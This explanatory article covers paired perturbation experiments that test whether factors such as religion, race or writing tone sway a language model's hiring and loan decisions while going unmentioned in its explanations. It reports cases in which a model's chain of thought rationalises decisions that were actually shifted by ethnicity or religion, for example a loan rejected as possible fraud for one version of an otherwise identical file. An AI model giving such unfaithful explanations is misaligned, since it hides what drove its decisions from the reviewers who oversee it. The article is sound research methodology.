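# Paired perturbation experiments: finding factors that sway a model's decisions but are missing from its explanations

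## From matched job applications to matched prompts

A paired perturbation experiment tests for hidden influences on a language model's decisions. A researcher gives the model two inputs that differ, as far as possible, in one respect, compares the decisions, and checks whether the model's written explanation cites the difference as a reason. Social scientists originally developed the core of this design to find out whether employers and landlords treat people differently because of race or sex. Researchers now ask the same kind of question about models acting as recruiters, loan officers or admissions officers.

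In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (released in May 2025) to approve or reject loan applications. Two of the files had the same financial details and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. (*Unverbalized Biases in LLMs*, an online demonstration based on the paper, gives the detail as membership of a mosque.) The model rejected one file and approved the other. Neither response cited religion. Both discussed the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, which was the same in both files. The model treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Across 2,500 such pairs, the model approved applicants from a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4 percent of responses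 gave religion as a reason.

To draw a conclusion from such pairs, a researcher has to establish both influence and omission. Influence means that changing the factor (the property under test, here religion) systematically shifts the decisions. Omission means that the explanations do not cite the factor as a reason. A factor that meets both conditions is an omitted factor, which Arcuschin and colleagues call an "unverbalized bias".

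It is normal for a factor to influence a decision. A loan decision should depend on the applicant's credit score, and even a questionable influence is easy to catch when the model states it. For example, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast openly cited demographics as a point in favour of some university applicants ("adds diversity value"). One can object to that reason, but finding it doesn't take an experiment. Explanations also routinely leave things out, because any file contains dozens of details that made no difference. Leaving out an applicant's home town is misleading only if the home town affected the decision.

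"Bias" here means a systematic shift in decisions, which may or may not be unfair. A paired experiment can detect the shift, but judging whether it is unfair requires knowledge of the job. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, recommended interviews 4.0 percentage points more often when a résumé mentioned Spanish. That would make sense for a job with Spanish-speaking customers, but one of the decisions that changed was for a mid-level IT job at Meta that did not require a second language.

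### Testers, then letters

Discrimination is hard to study by asking people about it, because those who discriminate have good reason to give the socially acceptable answer. Gaddis (2017) explains in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* that researchers turned to field experiments for this reason. Employment statistics are also limited, because employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record. A gap between two groups that look equally qualified on paper may therefore come from these unrecorded differences.

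An audit study avoids both problems by sending matched people to apply for the same job, home or loan. Oh and Yinger (2015) trace paired tests of the housing market to the 1950s, when scholars and community groups ran them together. Riach and Rich's (2002) survey of the method, *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, begins with W. W. Daniel's 1968 study, which used matched actors to study racial discrimination in English housing and employment. In a typical employment test, researchers chose two testers (for example, one white and one black), gave them equivalent work histories, and trained them together until their manner matched. The testers then approached the same employer half an hour or an hour apart. British teams always sent the minority tester first, so that if someone else took the job between the two visits, the result could not exaggerate discrimination against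 that tester.

Pairs of human testers were hard to match because people differ in many ways that training does not remove. The testers also usually knew what the study was for, so they might unintentionally act in ways that produced the expected result. Because testers were expensive, a study could afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair could then drive the finding.

In 1969 the British researchers Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke replaced the testers with written applications. In this variant, called the correspondence study, the researcher controls every word the employer reads, and other people can inspect the letters afterwards. But sending an employer two identical letters under different names would reveal the experiment, so the researcher has to write two different letters of equal strength and alternate them between the groups in case one is better.

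Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, dealt with the same limit by randomisation. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés, usually sending two stronger and two weaker ones to each. Within each quality level, they randomly chose which résumé got a distinctively Black name and which got a distinctively white one. No employer received two résumés that were identical except for the name, but across the whole sample the résumés under the two sets of names were alike on average, so any systematic difference in response had to come from the names.

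Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names. The economists estimated that a white name had the same effect on callbacks as eight more years of experience. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points for white names and 0.51 points for Black names, although neither increase is significant at the 5 percent level.

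The tally by advertisement is the closest precedent for the experiments on models. In 88 percent of cases the employer treated the two groups equally, nearly always by calling nobody. Applicants with White names did better at 111 advertisements and those with Black names at 46. Anyone who looked at only one of those 46 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the labour market, so the evidence lies in the imbalance between the two counts.

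*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) scaled the method up to 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies, with up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county. The plan was to send each job four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair. Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the white applicants and 23.0 percent of the Black ones within 30 days, a gap of 2.1 points after adjustment for the other details the experiment varied. The proportional gap is far smaller than in the earlier study (9 percent against 50), but much of that difference is due to a contact rate nearly three times as high. In percentage points, the gap is about two-thirds of the earlier one.

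Their result for gender shows that an average gap of zero can hide a good deal of influence. Men and women heard back equally often overall, but the gap between them varied widely from company to company, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so the differences cancelled out in the average.

These studies can show that a factor influenced a decision, but they can hardly show that an explanation omitted it, because employers who do not call back do not explain why. The closest thing to a stated reason in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data is the line "Equal Opportunity Employer" in some of the advertisements. Employers who printed it treated résumés with Black names no better than other employers did. This is a comparison of what employers said with what they did, but the line is a general declaration rather than an explanation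 of any particular decision.

### When the employer is a model

The method needed few changes to work on models instead of employers. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district and changed the names, pronouns and other indications of race and sex. This produced eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, which eight models then rated. The ratings differed moderately by race and gender. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) followed the earlier field experiments even more closely. They used the name lists and résumé-building procedure from Kline, Rose and Walters, and gave each of 14 models 24,024 Black-white pairs.

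A model can judge both versions of a file without remembering the first if the researcher opens a new conversation for each. Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs of applications so that employers would not notice the experiment, and Bertrand and Mullainathan varied fonts, layouts and cover letters. Gao and colleagues, who tested models, could use profiles that had the same education, work history, age and gender and differed only in the name. Each pair can therefore be compared directly, whereas the field researchers had to rely on differences between résumés averaging out over thousands of applications. It is still difficult to choose a name or phrase that conveys only the intended factor.

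Researchers can also test a model many times with little effort. Bertrand and Mullainathan were limited mainly by the number of new job openings each week. Kline, Rose and Walters aimed to send 1,000 applications to each company because they wanted to describe individual companies, which takes more than a handful of replies. Gao and colleagues obtained 48,048 decisions from each model for the race comparison alone, and each set came from a single decision-maker. This makes it practical to look for effects of a few percentage points and to test factors that nobody had a strong reason to suspect.

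A model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Most models choose each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word, and Gao and colleagues chose that setting to keep the decisions fixed. Arcuschin and colleagues used 0.7 and collected one response to each version of a file, so any single flip in their data, including the one that followed the sentence about religion, could be due to chance. Only a tendency across many pairs shows influence. Human recruiters are presumably inconsistent too, but a field researcher can't measure this by giving a recruiter the same résumé twice. With a model, anyone can measure it by rerunning the unedited file.

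The largest change is that a model will give a written reason for every decision if the researcher asks for one. Gao and colleagues asked only for a "yes" or "no", so their experiment measures how a factor influences decisions but cannot test whether the model leaves that factor out of its explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues collected the reasoning along with the decision, so they could compare that reasoning with the effect of the edit.

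### Why the written reasons matter

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Developers adopted the technique because models do better on complex problems when they write out intermediate steps. More important here, the chain of thought is in ordinary language, whereas nobody can simply read the enormous amount of arithmetic inside the model. A bank could have an employee, or another model, read the reasoning behind each loan decision and stop any that rested on the applicant's religion. People who worry about more capable systems hope to catch dangerous plans in the same way, before the system acts on them.

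That kind of oversight depends on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the decision. An explanation can be fluent, relevant and correct in every detail and still be unfaithful if it omits a factor that changed the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues make no claim about why models omit such factors. They treat the chain of thought as one more output to check, because a reviewer who relies on it will miss an omitted factor whether or not the omission was deliberate.

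How much a chain of thought can be expected to reveal probably depends on the task. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a distinction that Scott Emmons and co-workers drew in 2025 between reasoning that carries out a computation and reasoning that rationalises an answer. If a problem is too long to solve without written steps, the model has to carry out part of the computation in the text. A yes-or-no hiring decision doesn't require written steps. Gao and colleagues switched off the hidden reasoning of the models that had it, and still got one-word verdicts. The reasoning a model writes for such a decision can easily be rationalisation, so a high rate of omission here need not carry over to a long mathematical proof.

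Another pair from the loan experiment shows how convincing a rationalisation can be. A 55-year-old janitor in Dayton, Ohio, with a stated income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567, wanted to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the file listed the applicant as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected the application. When the file listed the applicant as African American, the model cited a "strong income level" and approved it. A credit officer who saw only the rejection would have no reason to object, since questioning the income is, if anything, better underwriting than accepting it. Across 1,490 pairs, the model approved minority applicants 6.0 percentage points more often, and it cited ethnicity in 1.7 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

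## Building pairs that differ in one factor

The edit to the janitor's loan application changed only "Caucasian" to "African American" and kept the name, Andre Thompson. But few people mention their ethnicity when they ask for a loan, and a lender might read something into its mention here. Every kind of edit has side effects like this one, so the choice of edit determines which side effects a researcher needs to check for.

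### What else each edit changes

Stating the attribute outright leaves no doubt about it, but can make the file unnatural. Some of Arcuschin and colleagues' gender edits produced phrases such as "male Director of Information Technology", which people don't normally write on a résumé. Models may also react differently when the attribute is spelled out. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) cites work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in which models responded more favorably to an explicit mention of a group than to the same information conveyed indirectly.

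Swapping a name or a pronoun keeps the text natural. One edit in the hiring experiment turned "Allison Kelly (She/her)" into "Allen Kelly (He/him)" and left the career history alone. Both versions have to list pronouns, because listing them at all is a separate cue. (Arcuschin and colleagues tested that cue too. One model accepted 27.5 percent of résumés with pronouns and 29.1 percent without, a difference short of significance.)

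Real files also contain details that contradict the new name. Gaebler and colleagues removed mentions of a spouse, being a mother or father, and ethnic background from real teachers' applications. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the redacted files, which may contain jobs held mostly by one sex or dialect in the interview transcripts. Since 67 percent of the real applicants were women, a male name probably clashed with the remaining clues more often than a female name did.

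Adding an affiliation can signal race without changing the applicant's name. Arcuschin and colleagues' edits included "Proud member of Alpha Phi Alpha Fraternity, Inc.", a historically Black fraternity. If the other version lists no affiliation, the edit also gives one applicant a university connection and a professional network. The obvious fix is to add a comparable affiliation to the other version.

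When the researcher deletes a sentence instead, the missing detail is open to interpretation. A résumé that doesn't mention relocation may belong to someone who refuses to move or to someone who didn't think to bring it up. Including "willing to relocate" also makes the candidate seem keener on the job. For categorical attributes, Arcuschin and colleagues avoided part of this problem by requiring a specific opposite, so that a minority religion was compared with a majority religion rather than with no mention of religion.

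Some factors, such as formality, run through the whole text, so researchers usually have a model rewrite it. This approach is the most likely to introduce unintended changes. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' published examples, an applicant wants $73,937 for a vacation. In the casual version, the applicant wants to "just relax and have some great times". In the formal version, the vacation is "much-needed" and the applicant writes of "allowing my family and me to recharge". Google's Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual request and approved the formal one, and across 1,490 pairs, formal applications did 4.4 percentage points better. But in this pair, only the formal applicant mentions a family, which could account for the different decisions as much as the tone could.

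Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe the same risk for model-written résumés. If one process writes both the original and the variant, the applicant's apparent qualifications may change along with the identity. To guard against this, they first generate résumés with no sign of identity, then have a model insert one characteristic under instructions to leave the qualifications alone. This makes the changes easier to inspect, but the second step still depends on a model following an instruction. The prompt behind the vacation example also included an instruction to keep everything else constant.

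A model asked to write the same edit again will also word it differently. To measure the effect of this, Arcuschin and colleagues regenerated the edits for nine factors three times and gave them to Gemma 3 12B at temperature zero, so any variation had to come from the edits. The direction of the effect never changed, and the estimates typically varied by less than a percentage point. That variation still matters when the effects are small. For example, one edit that made candidates female raised acceptance by 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points in the three rounds.

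### What a first name conveys

Most experiments on race use names, and a name conveys more than race. When a cue carries information besides the factor it stands for, its effect may not be the effect of that factor. This problem is called signal confounding.

Class is the best-documented example. Fryer and Levitt (2004), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, found that names had become a strong signal of socioeconomic status among Black Americans born in the preceding two decades. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, gives an example from New York birth records. For both DaQuan and Jabari, about 92 percent of the boys given the name have Black mothers. But only 12.8 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8 percent of those who chose Jabari.

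Names like Jabari would avoid this problem, but readers recognise them as Black less reliably. Gaddis asked 7,881 people which race or ethnicity they associated with various names. Respondents identified Black names as Black 91.8 percent of the time when the names came from the quarter with the least educated mothers, but only 59.5 percent of the time when they came from the quarter with the most educated mothers. A researcher who wants a clear racial cue will therefore tend to pick names that also suggest poverty. Adding a typically Black surname helps somewhat, raising average recognition of the Black first names from 75.0 to 82.5 percent.

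Readers might not know how educated the parents of people with a particular name tend to be. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) therefore asked 11,530 respondents in five surveys what they assumed about people with different names. Respondents assumed that someone with a typically Black or Hispanic name had less education, a lower income and a lower social class than someone with a typically white name. In the fifth survey, the researchers stated the person's education, as a résumé does, and respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class. The gap was much smaller when the person had a degree from a private Ivy League university.

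There is good evidence that names convey class to human decision-makers, but little evidence that this drives the results of name-based studies. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that the employers in their study inferred class from the names. *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* (2017) reports that a reanalysis of an audit of legislators found no evidence that they responded to what the names conveyed about class. These findings may not hold for models. Vohra and Ravikiran, who used names to test five models, acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from the names' class connotations.

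Names chosen to signal race may also signal age. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most strongly signal age, and that people are much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as white than as Black. Using birth records to match names by age doesn't solve this, because the age people associate with a name is often far from the average age of the people who have it.

Names meant to signal the same race can also differ in how often readers perceive it. When the first names were paired with a Black surname, more than 95 percent of Gaddis's respondents identified Jamal, DaShawn and Tanisha as Black, but fewer than 65 percent did so for Bria, Sade and Lyric. An experiment that used Bria might find no effect of race because many readers didn't perceive the name as Black. Gaddis suspects that something like this happened in one of three similar audits of for-profit college credentials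 in the labour market, which were run at about the same time but differed in their findings on race. The team that found no racial discrimination had used generic or white first names with Black surnames. The studies differed in other ways too, so this remains a conjecture, but a pretest of the names could have settled it. Among 89 correspondence studies that used names to convey race, Gaddis found that fewer than one in five had pretested the names.

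*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides a public database with ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames. It also has ratings for 336 of the first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, which vary widely even among names for the same race and gender. Researchers can use these ratings to look for names that differ in perceived race but are close on the other characteristics. Vohra and Ravikiran took 40 full names from this database, five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. But the ratings describe what people perceive, and a model may have learned different associations.

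Distinctive names are also atypical of the group they signal, however carefully researchers select them. Only 18.9 percent of the Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 received a name that was more common among children of Black mothers than among children of white mothers. An experiment with such names reveals little about how a model would treat a Black applicant called Joshua or Ashley.

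### Howard and Morehouse against Georgetown and Emory

An employer can remove names from résumés before a model reads them, but other details might still convey race. To test this, Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added one line to anonymised résumés: "Affiliations: Active Member, [College Name] Alumni Tech Network". They filled in Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions, to suggest a Black applicant, and Georgetown University or Emory University to suggest a white one.

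The two versions are mostly well matched. Both contain the same line, so any credit for belonging to a professional network goes to both applicants. The choice of colleges also controls for region, since Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta. Karvonen and Marks also aimed for broadly comparable academic standing, but they acknowledge that a college can still convey prestige, region and academic focus along with race. Morehouse also differs from Emory in being a men's college, whereas Emory admits both sexes.

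The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, so if Georgetown and Emory are more prestigious, prestige would have worked against the effect. Other differences between the colleges, such as the subjects they are known for, could still explain it.

Karvonen and Marks's best evidence that race was responsible comes from changing the models' internal activity. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between Black and white people in a separate set of synthetic texts. When they neutralised that difference while the model processed the résumés, the preference for the historically Black colleges shrank considerably. This should have had little effect if the preference had come from something else, such as a college's strength in computing. However, the test requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial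 models. It also doesn't fully avoid the problem with names, because if the synthetic texts conveyed race partly through names, the internal difference may include whatever else those names convey.

Gaebler and colleagues replaced each applicant's real college with one drawn at random, regardless of race, from three large and diverse Texas universities of similar rank. This is the right choice for an experiment about names, because it keeps the college from contradicting or reinforcing the race that the name suggests. Karvonen and Marks needed colleges that do suggest race, because they were asking what a model can infer when the name is removed.

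### Writers who know the hypothesis

Live testers usually knew the purpose of the study, and their behaviour was part of the cue. A Black tester who expected a refusal might seem less confident, ask fewer questions or leave sooner, and the researchers would record the employer's reaction to that behaviour as a reaction to race. A tester who was anxious to be fair might make an extra effort, which could bias the result in the opposite direction. Training couldn't stop the testers from knowing which of them was expected to meet discrimination.

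A letter has no expectations, which is one of the main reasons that researchers moved to paper. The price, as Gaddis notes, is that they give up the direct impression of race that a person makes and rely on names instead. (Paper does not answer the economists' objection about unequal variance, which applies even to perfectly matched applications.)

Even with written applications, the person who writes them can still introduce bias. Someone who knows which applicant is meant to be Black could write that application a little worse without noticing. Bertrand and Mullainathan guarded against this by assigning names at random, so the strength of a résumé could not depend on the name it would later receive.

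When a model writes the edits, it too is given the hypothesis. In Arcuschin and colleagues' method, a model first proposes a factor and a direction, such as "Favors Male", and gives one instruction for moving a file towards it and another for moving a file away from it. A model then writes both versions in a single response, labelled positive and negative. For the résumés, its prompt even explains that the purpose is bias research. With this information the model can easily exaggerate the contrast, and sometimes it did. For the factor "less tech experience", one version was supposed to mention more technical work than the other. The model added programming languages, development methods and leadership of software projects, so the two résumés described applicants with very different qualifications.

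The generator might also write better prose for whichever version it was told to promote. The published results allow a check for gender, because the method tested that factor in both directions. In the hiring experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 5.1 percentage points fewer candidates when one edit promoted "male", and 2.8 points more when another promoted "female". If better writing had caused the differences, the promoted version should have done better both times. The method promoted formality and Spanish ability in only one direction, so the same check isn't possible for them.

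The simplest way to avoid unintended changes is to edit the text with a program instead of a model wherever possible. A program that replaces one name with another leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged. When a factor such as tone requires the model to rewrite the text, a researcher has to inspect the results.

### Whether race can vary on its own

Another objection, which applies even to a perfect edit, is that "the same person, but of another race" is not a coherent comparison.

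*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) describes an objection to a test for employment discrimination from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causation. Under this test, a case depends on whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Critics reply that this treats race as if it were only skin colour. In the United States, race also shapes where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them. The critics see these things as part of what race is, so they think a researcher cannot hold them constant while changing race.

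If the researcher changes only the name, the file describes a Black applicant whose life matches a particular white applicant's in every other recorded detail. Changing the schools, neighbourhood and memberships too may make the file more typical, but the two applicants would no longer have the same record.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, goes further and argues that no measurement of this kind can detect discrimination, because discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one used to describe an action and judge it at the same time, like "cruel". Deciding whether an action was discriminatory requires an account of the social meanings that make up a category such as race, and a moral theory of what is fair given those meanings, and a difference in outcomes between two otherwise identical files provides neither.

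The usual reply is to claim only that the experiment estimates the effect of a cue, which a researcher can change. If replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" shifts a model's decisions, that result holds whatever race is. A more ambitious version, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe as the predominant view in research on causal inference, defines the effect of race as the effect of perceiving someone's race. It commonly equates this with disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) propose treating race as a cluster of components and studying the effect of changing one of them.

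The modest reply is mostly enough for studying omitted factors. A bank would want to know that a model's approvals depend on applicants' names, even if philosophers disagree about whether this is an effect of race. Kohler-Hausmann's argument is stronger against the further inference from "the name mattered" to "the model discriminated".

The modest reply has a drawback when we check explanations for omissions, because we need the right label for a cue to tell whether it is missing. Suppose a name lowers a model's estimate of an applicant's schooling, and the model's explanation openly includes doubts about that schooling. A check for mentions of race would find none and record an omission, even though the explanation included what the model had inferred from the name.

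Race is an especially hard case, but the same difficulty arises with plain numbers. One of Arcuschin and colleagues' edits raised a loan applicant's income from $90,000 to $210,000 and left everything else in the file unchanged, including the debt-to-income ratio. Raising income has to change the debts, the ratio, or both, so for the ratio to stay the same, the applicant's debts must have more than doubled too.

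### Checking the edits

Every cue suggests something besides the factor being tested, so it helps to use several cues whose side effects differ. A distinctively Black first name suggests less schooling, whereas all four colleges in Karvonen and Marks's comparison imply a university education. The models they tested favoured Black applicants under both kinds of cue, so perceived schooling is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise tested six versions of the gender edit and seven of the race edit in hiring.

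Different cues for the same factor can give opposite results. When Arcuschin and colleagues tested religion on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, applicants described outright as Muslim did 4.2 percentage points better than those described as Buddhist. But when names conveyed the religion, applicants with Buddhist names did 3.2 points better than those with Muslim names. A researcher using only one cue would have reported a preference whose direction depended on the choice of cue. Matching results are also weaker evidence if the cues share a side effect, as when a name and a neighbourhood both suggest a low income.

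Comparison edits can help show which part of a cue affects a decision. A preference for Spanish speakers might be a preference for anyone with a second language, or it might involve the ethnicity that Spanish suggests. To test this, Arcuschin and colleagues replaced Spanish with French, German or Mandarin, using 200 pairs for each language and model. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in the four models they tested. The effects of French and German were between −2.5 and 2.0 points, and those of Mandarin were between zero and 5.5. These results fit an ethnic or cultural component, but the evidence is thin because none of the effects survived the full statistical procedure and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, where the preference had originally appeared. The original edit also sometimes added more than a language. For example, "Fluent in Spanish and experienced in bilingual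 education" also gives a teacher relevant work experience.

A placebo edit changes something that should not matter. If the real edit adds a sentence about religion, the placebo might add an equally long sentence about a hobby in the same place. If the hobby sentence shifts decisions just as much, the likely cause is the extra sentence rather than the religion. Length and position need to match so that the placebo tests the effect of adding a full sentence at that point in the text.

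Vohra and Ravikiran built placebos into comparisons of four candidates. In some sets, the candidates had names from the same racial group and sex, and differed only in their hobbies or in their neighbourhoods, which were comparable. The models ranked all four equally every time. They also did so when the names differed in race, so the ties could not be a special response to race. In other sets, where the applications varied in quality, the researchers sorted same-group names into meaningless pseudo-groups to see how large a difference the design would produce by itself. Any placebo has a weakness, because the researcher has to guess what is irrelevant, and a hobby such as sailing also suggests money.

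A manipulation check tests whether the cue conveyed the intended factor. Gaebler and colleagues showed the models the edited applications again and asked for the applicant's race and gender instead of a rating. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time. Many of the failures came from less powerful models that gave nonsensical answers or declined to answer. The check can reveal a cue that is too weak, such as the name Bria, but it can't show that the cue conveys nothing else. To test for other associations, a researcher could also ask the model to guess the applicant's class, education and age, much as Crabtree and colleagues and Johfre asked people. Even if a model can identify an applicant's race when asked, it may not have used race in its decision.

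The last safeguard is to inspect the pairs and discard bad ones. Arcuschin and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rate up to 100 pairs per factor on a five-point scale. They kept a factor only if at least three-quarters of its pairs scored 4 or 5, which removed 42 percent of the candidate factors. An edit for school prestige failed because it often replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year associate degree from a community college, which changed the level of the degree too. An edit for age gave the older applicant a twenty-year career and the younger one a three-year career, so it also changed experience.

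The researchers could not isolate résumé length with the edits they tried. In 40 pairs they examined by hand, the long versions were on average 4.9 percent longer than the originals, while the short ones were 34.9 percent shorter. The shortened résumés had lost achievements, skills and, in three cases, an entire job, so a preference for the longer version could be a sensible preference for more information.

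A judge of this kind can make mistakes. One of the researchers independently rated 75 pairs, and the researcher's rating was within one point of the judge's 80 percent of the time. On a five-point scale with a cutoff between 3 and 4, a one-point difference can decide whether a pair counts as acceptable. The judge can also miss problems because its instructions are to accept any change that the factor directly entails and to look for unrelated changes in the text. If "Jamal" replaces "Brad" and every other word stays the same, the judge has no unrelated change to find, although readers may associate the two names with different social classes.

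## Measuring whether the edit changed the decision

Once the pairs exist, the model decides both versions of every file, and each pair falls into one of four groups. Take an invented experiment with 1,000 loan files, in which the model sees each file once with the factor and once without it:

| | Approved without the factor | Rejected without the factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved with the factor** | 600 | 65 | 665 |
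| **Rejected with the factor** | 35 | 300 | 335 |
| **Total** | 635 | 365 | 1,000 |

The model approved 66.5 percent of the files with the factor and 63.5 percent without it, a net effect of 3 percentage points. The 600 files it approved both times cancel out in the subtraction, which leaves the 65 it approved only with the factor and the 35 it approved only without it, or (65 − 35) / 1,000.

The 65 and the 35 are the discordant pairs. Together they make up 10 percent of the sample, which is the discordance rate (many papers call it the flip rate). The net effect cannot exceed the discordance rate, and equals it only when the decisions in all discordant pairs change in the same direction.

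### McNemar's test

A split of 65 to 35 could be due to chance. McNemar's test starts by assuming that the factor makes no difference. The two versions of a file are then interchangeable, so a pair with different decisions is equally likely to favour either version, and 100 such pairs should behave like 100 tosses of a fair coin. The test leaves out the 900 pairs with matching decisions because they favour neither version.

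The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum. A common variant, the continuity correction, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. With a difference of 30 and a sum of 100, this gives (30 − 1)² / 100 = 8.41. If the factor had no effect, the probability of a value at least this large (the p-value) would be about 0.004.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the correction. They calculated error rates for 9,595 scenarios. The corrected test's false-positive rate averaged only about 2 percent, when up to 5 percent was allowed, so the test misses real effects unnecessarily. The choice hardly matters in the loan example, where the uncorrected statistic is 9.00 and p is about 0.003. It can matter with fewer discordant pairs. In a study of 161 cancer patients, 16 changed in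 one direction and 6 in the other, which gives p = 0.033 without the correction and 0.055 with it.

The p-value measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. If the same 65 and 35 discordant pairs had come from 100,000 files, p would be the same but the net effect would be only 0.03 points. The net effect therefore needs its own confidence interval. In the loan example, the 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 5 points.

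Claude Sonnet 4's preference for applicants from minority religions shows a similar pattern. A net effect of 3.7 points over 2,500 pairs means about 92 more approvals for minority-religion applicants. The p-value that Arcuschin and colleagues report, just under one in a million, implies roughly 350 discordant pairs. In about 220 of these, the model approved only the minority-religion applicant, and in about 130 only the majority-religion one. A model can give two different answers to the same file, so those 130 pairs don't show that it penalised the minority applicants for their religion.

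### Submitting the same file twice

An identical-input control measures how often this happens. The researcher submits the same file twice in separate conversations and counts how often the decisions differ. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients. Pairs of runs on the same patient differed in 8.7 percent of decisions. This noise rate was 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care, but 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled substances, a judgement for which the prompt gave no criteria. The overall rate also varied across six models, from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, so a noise rate from one model or question is a poor guide to another.

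Most of the noise comes from borderline files. If a model approves a file with probability p, two submissions of that file get different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50 percent for a file the model approves half the time and about 2 percent for one it approves 99 times out of 100.

Bellibatlu and colleagues show that if the factor changes the probability of approval from p to q, the expected discordance rate is the average of the two versions' noise rates plus (q − p)². Because the difference is squared, a small effect barely changes the discordance rate. If the factor raises a file's chance of approval from 45 to 55 percent, the net effect is 10 points, but the expected discordance rate rises only from 49.5 to 50.5 percent.

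Two different models could have produced the loan table. One always gives the same answer to the same file, so the factor changed 65 denials to approvals and 35 approvals to denials. The other is noisy, so its answer to the same file can vary, and the factor raises every applicant's chance of approval by 3 points. That effect adds only 0.03² to the noisy model's discordance rate, or less than one discordant pair in 1,000. McNemar's test gives the same result for both models. But if the researcher submitted the 1,000 files twice without any edit, the consistent model would produce no discordant pairs and the noisy one about 100.

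Researchers need to run this control on both versions, because an edit can also make a decision less noisy. Suppose an edit raises a file's chance of approval from 60 to 90 percent. The original and the edited file will get different decisions 42 percent of the time, but two copies of the original will differ 48 percent of the time. A researcher who ran the control only on the original would see less discordance between the versions than between copies of the original, and might miss a 30-point effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues also recommend mixing the runs in random order, since a provider may update a model without announcing it.

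A control can easily go wrong, as one did in their own pilot. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, which looked like an effect until the control, which was meant to be identical to the reference condition, changed 5 of 24. They then discovered that they had reworded one of the prompts in the reference condition, so the two were not identical, and they discarded the control's noise estimate.

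Rerunning identical inputs also doesn't measure how a model reacts to harmless changes in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1 percent. In another medical dataset, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than sampling noise could explain, but in 12 of those 14 the change did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. Like any placebo edit, the paraphrase has to match the real edit in size, because larger rewrites change more answers.

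However, similar discordance rates don't show that gender has no effect. A small directional effect barely raises the discordance rate, so a paraphrase that pushes answers in no particular direction could change just as many of them as the gender edit. For yes-or-no decisions, it is better to compare net effects too.

### Why temperature zero does not remove all the noise

Identical inputs should give identical outputs at temperature zero, but they often don't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending a Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

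The cause is that computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can affect the order of addition. The differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may then change. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. That software made the model slower, and users of a commercial service normally can't choose it.

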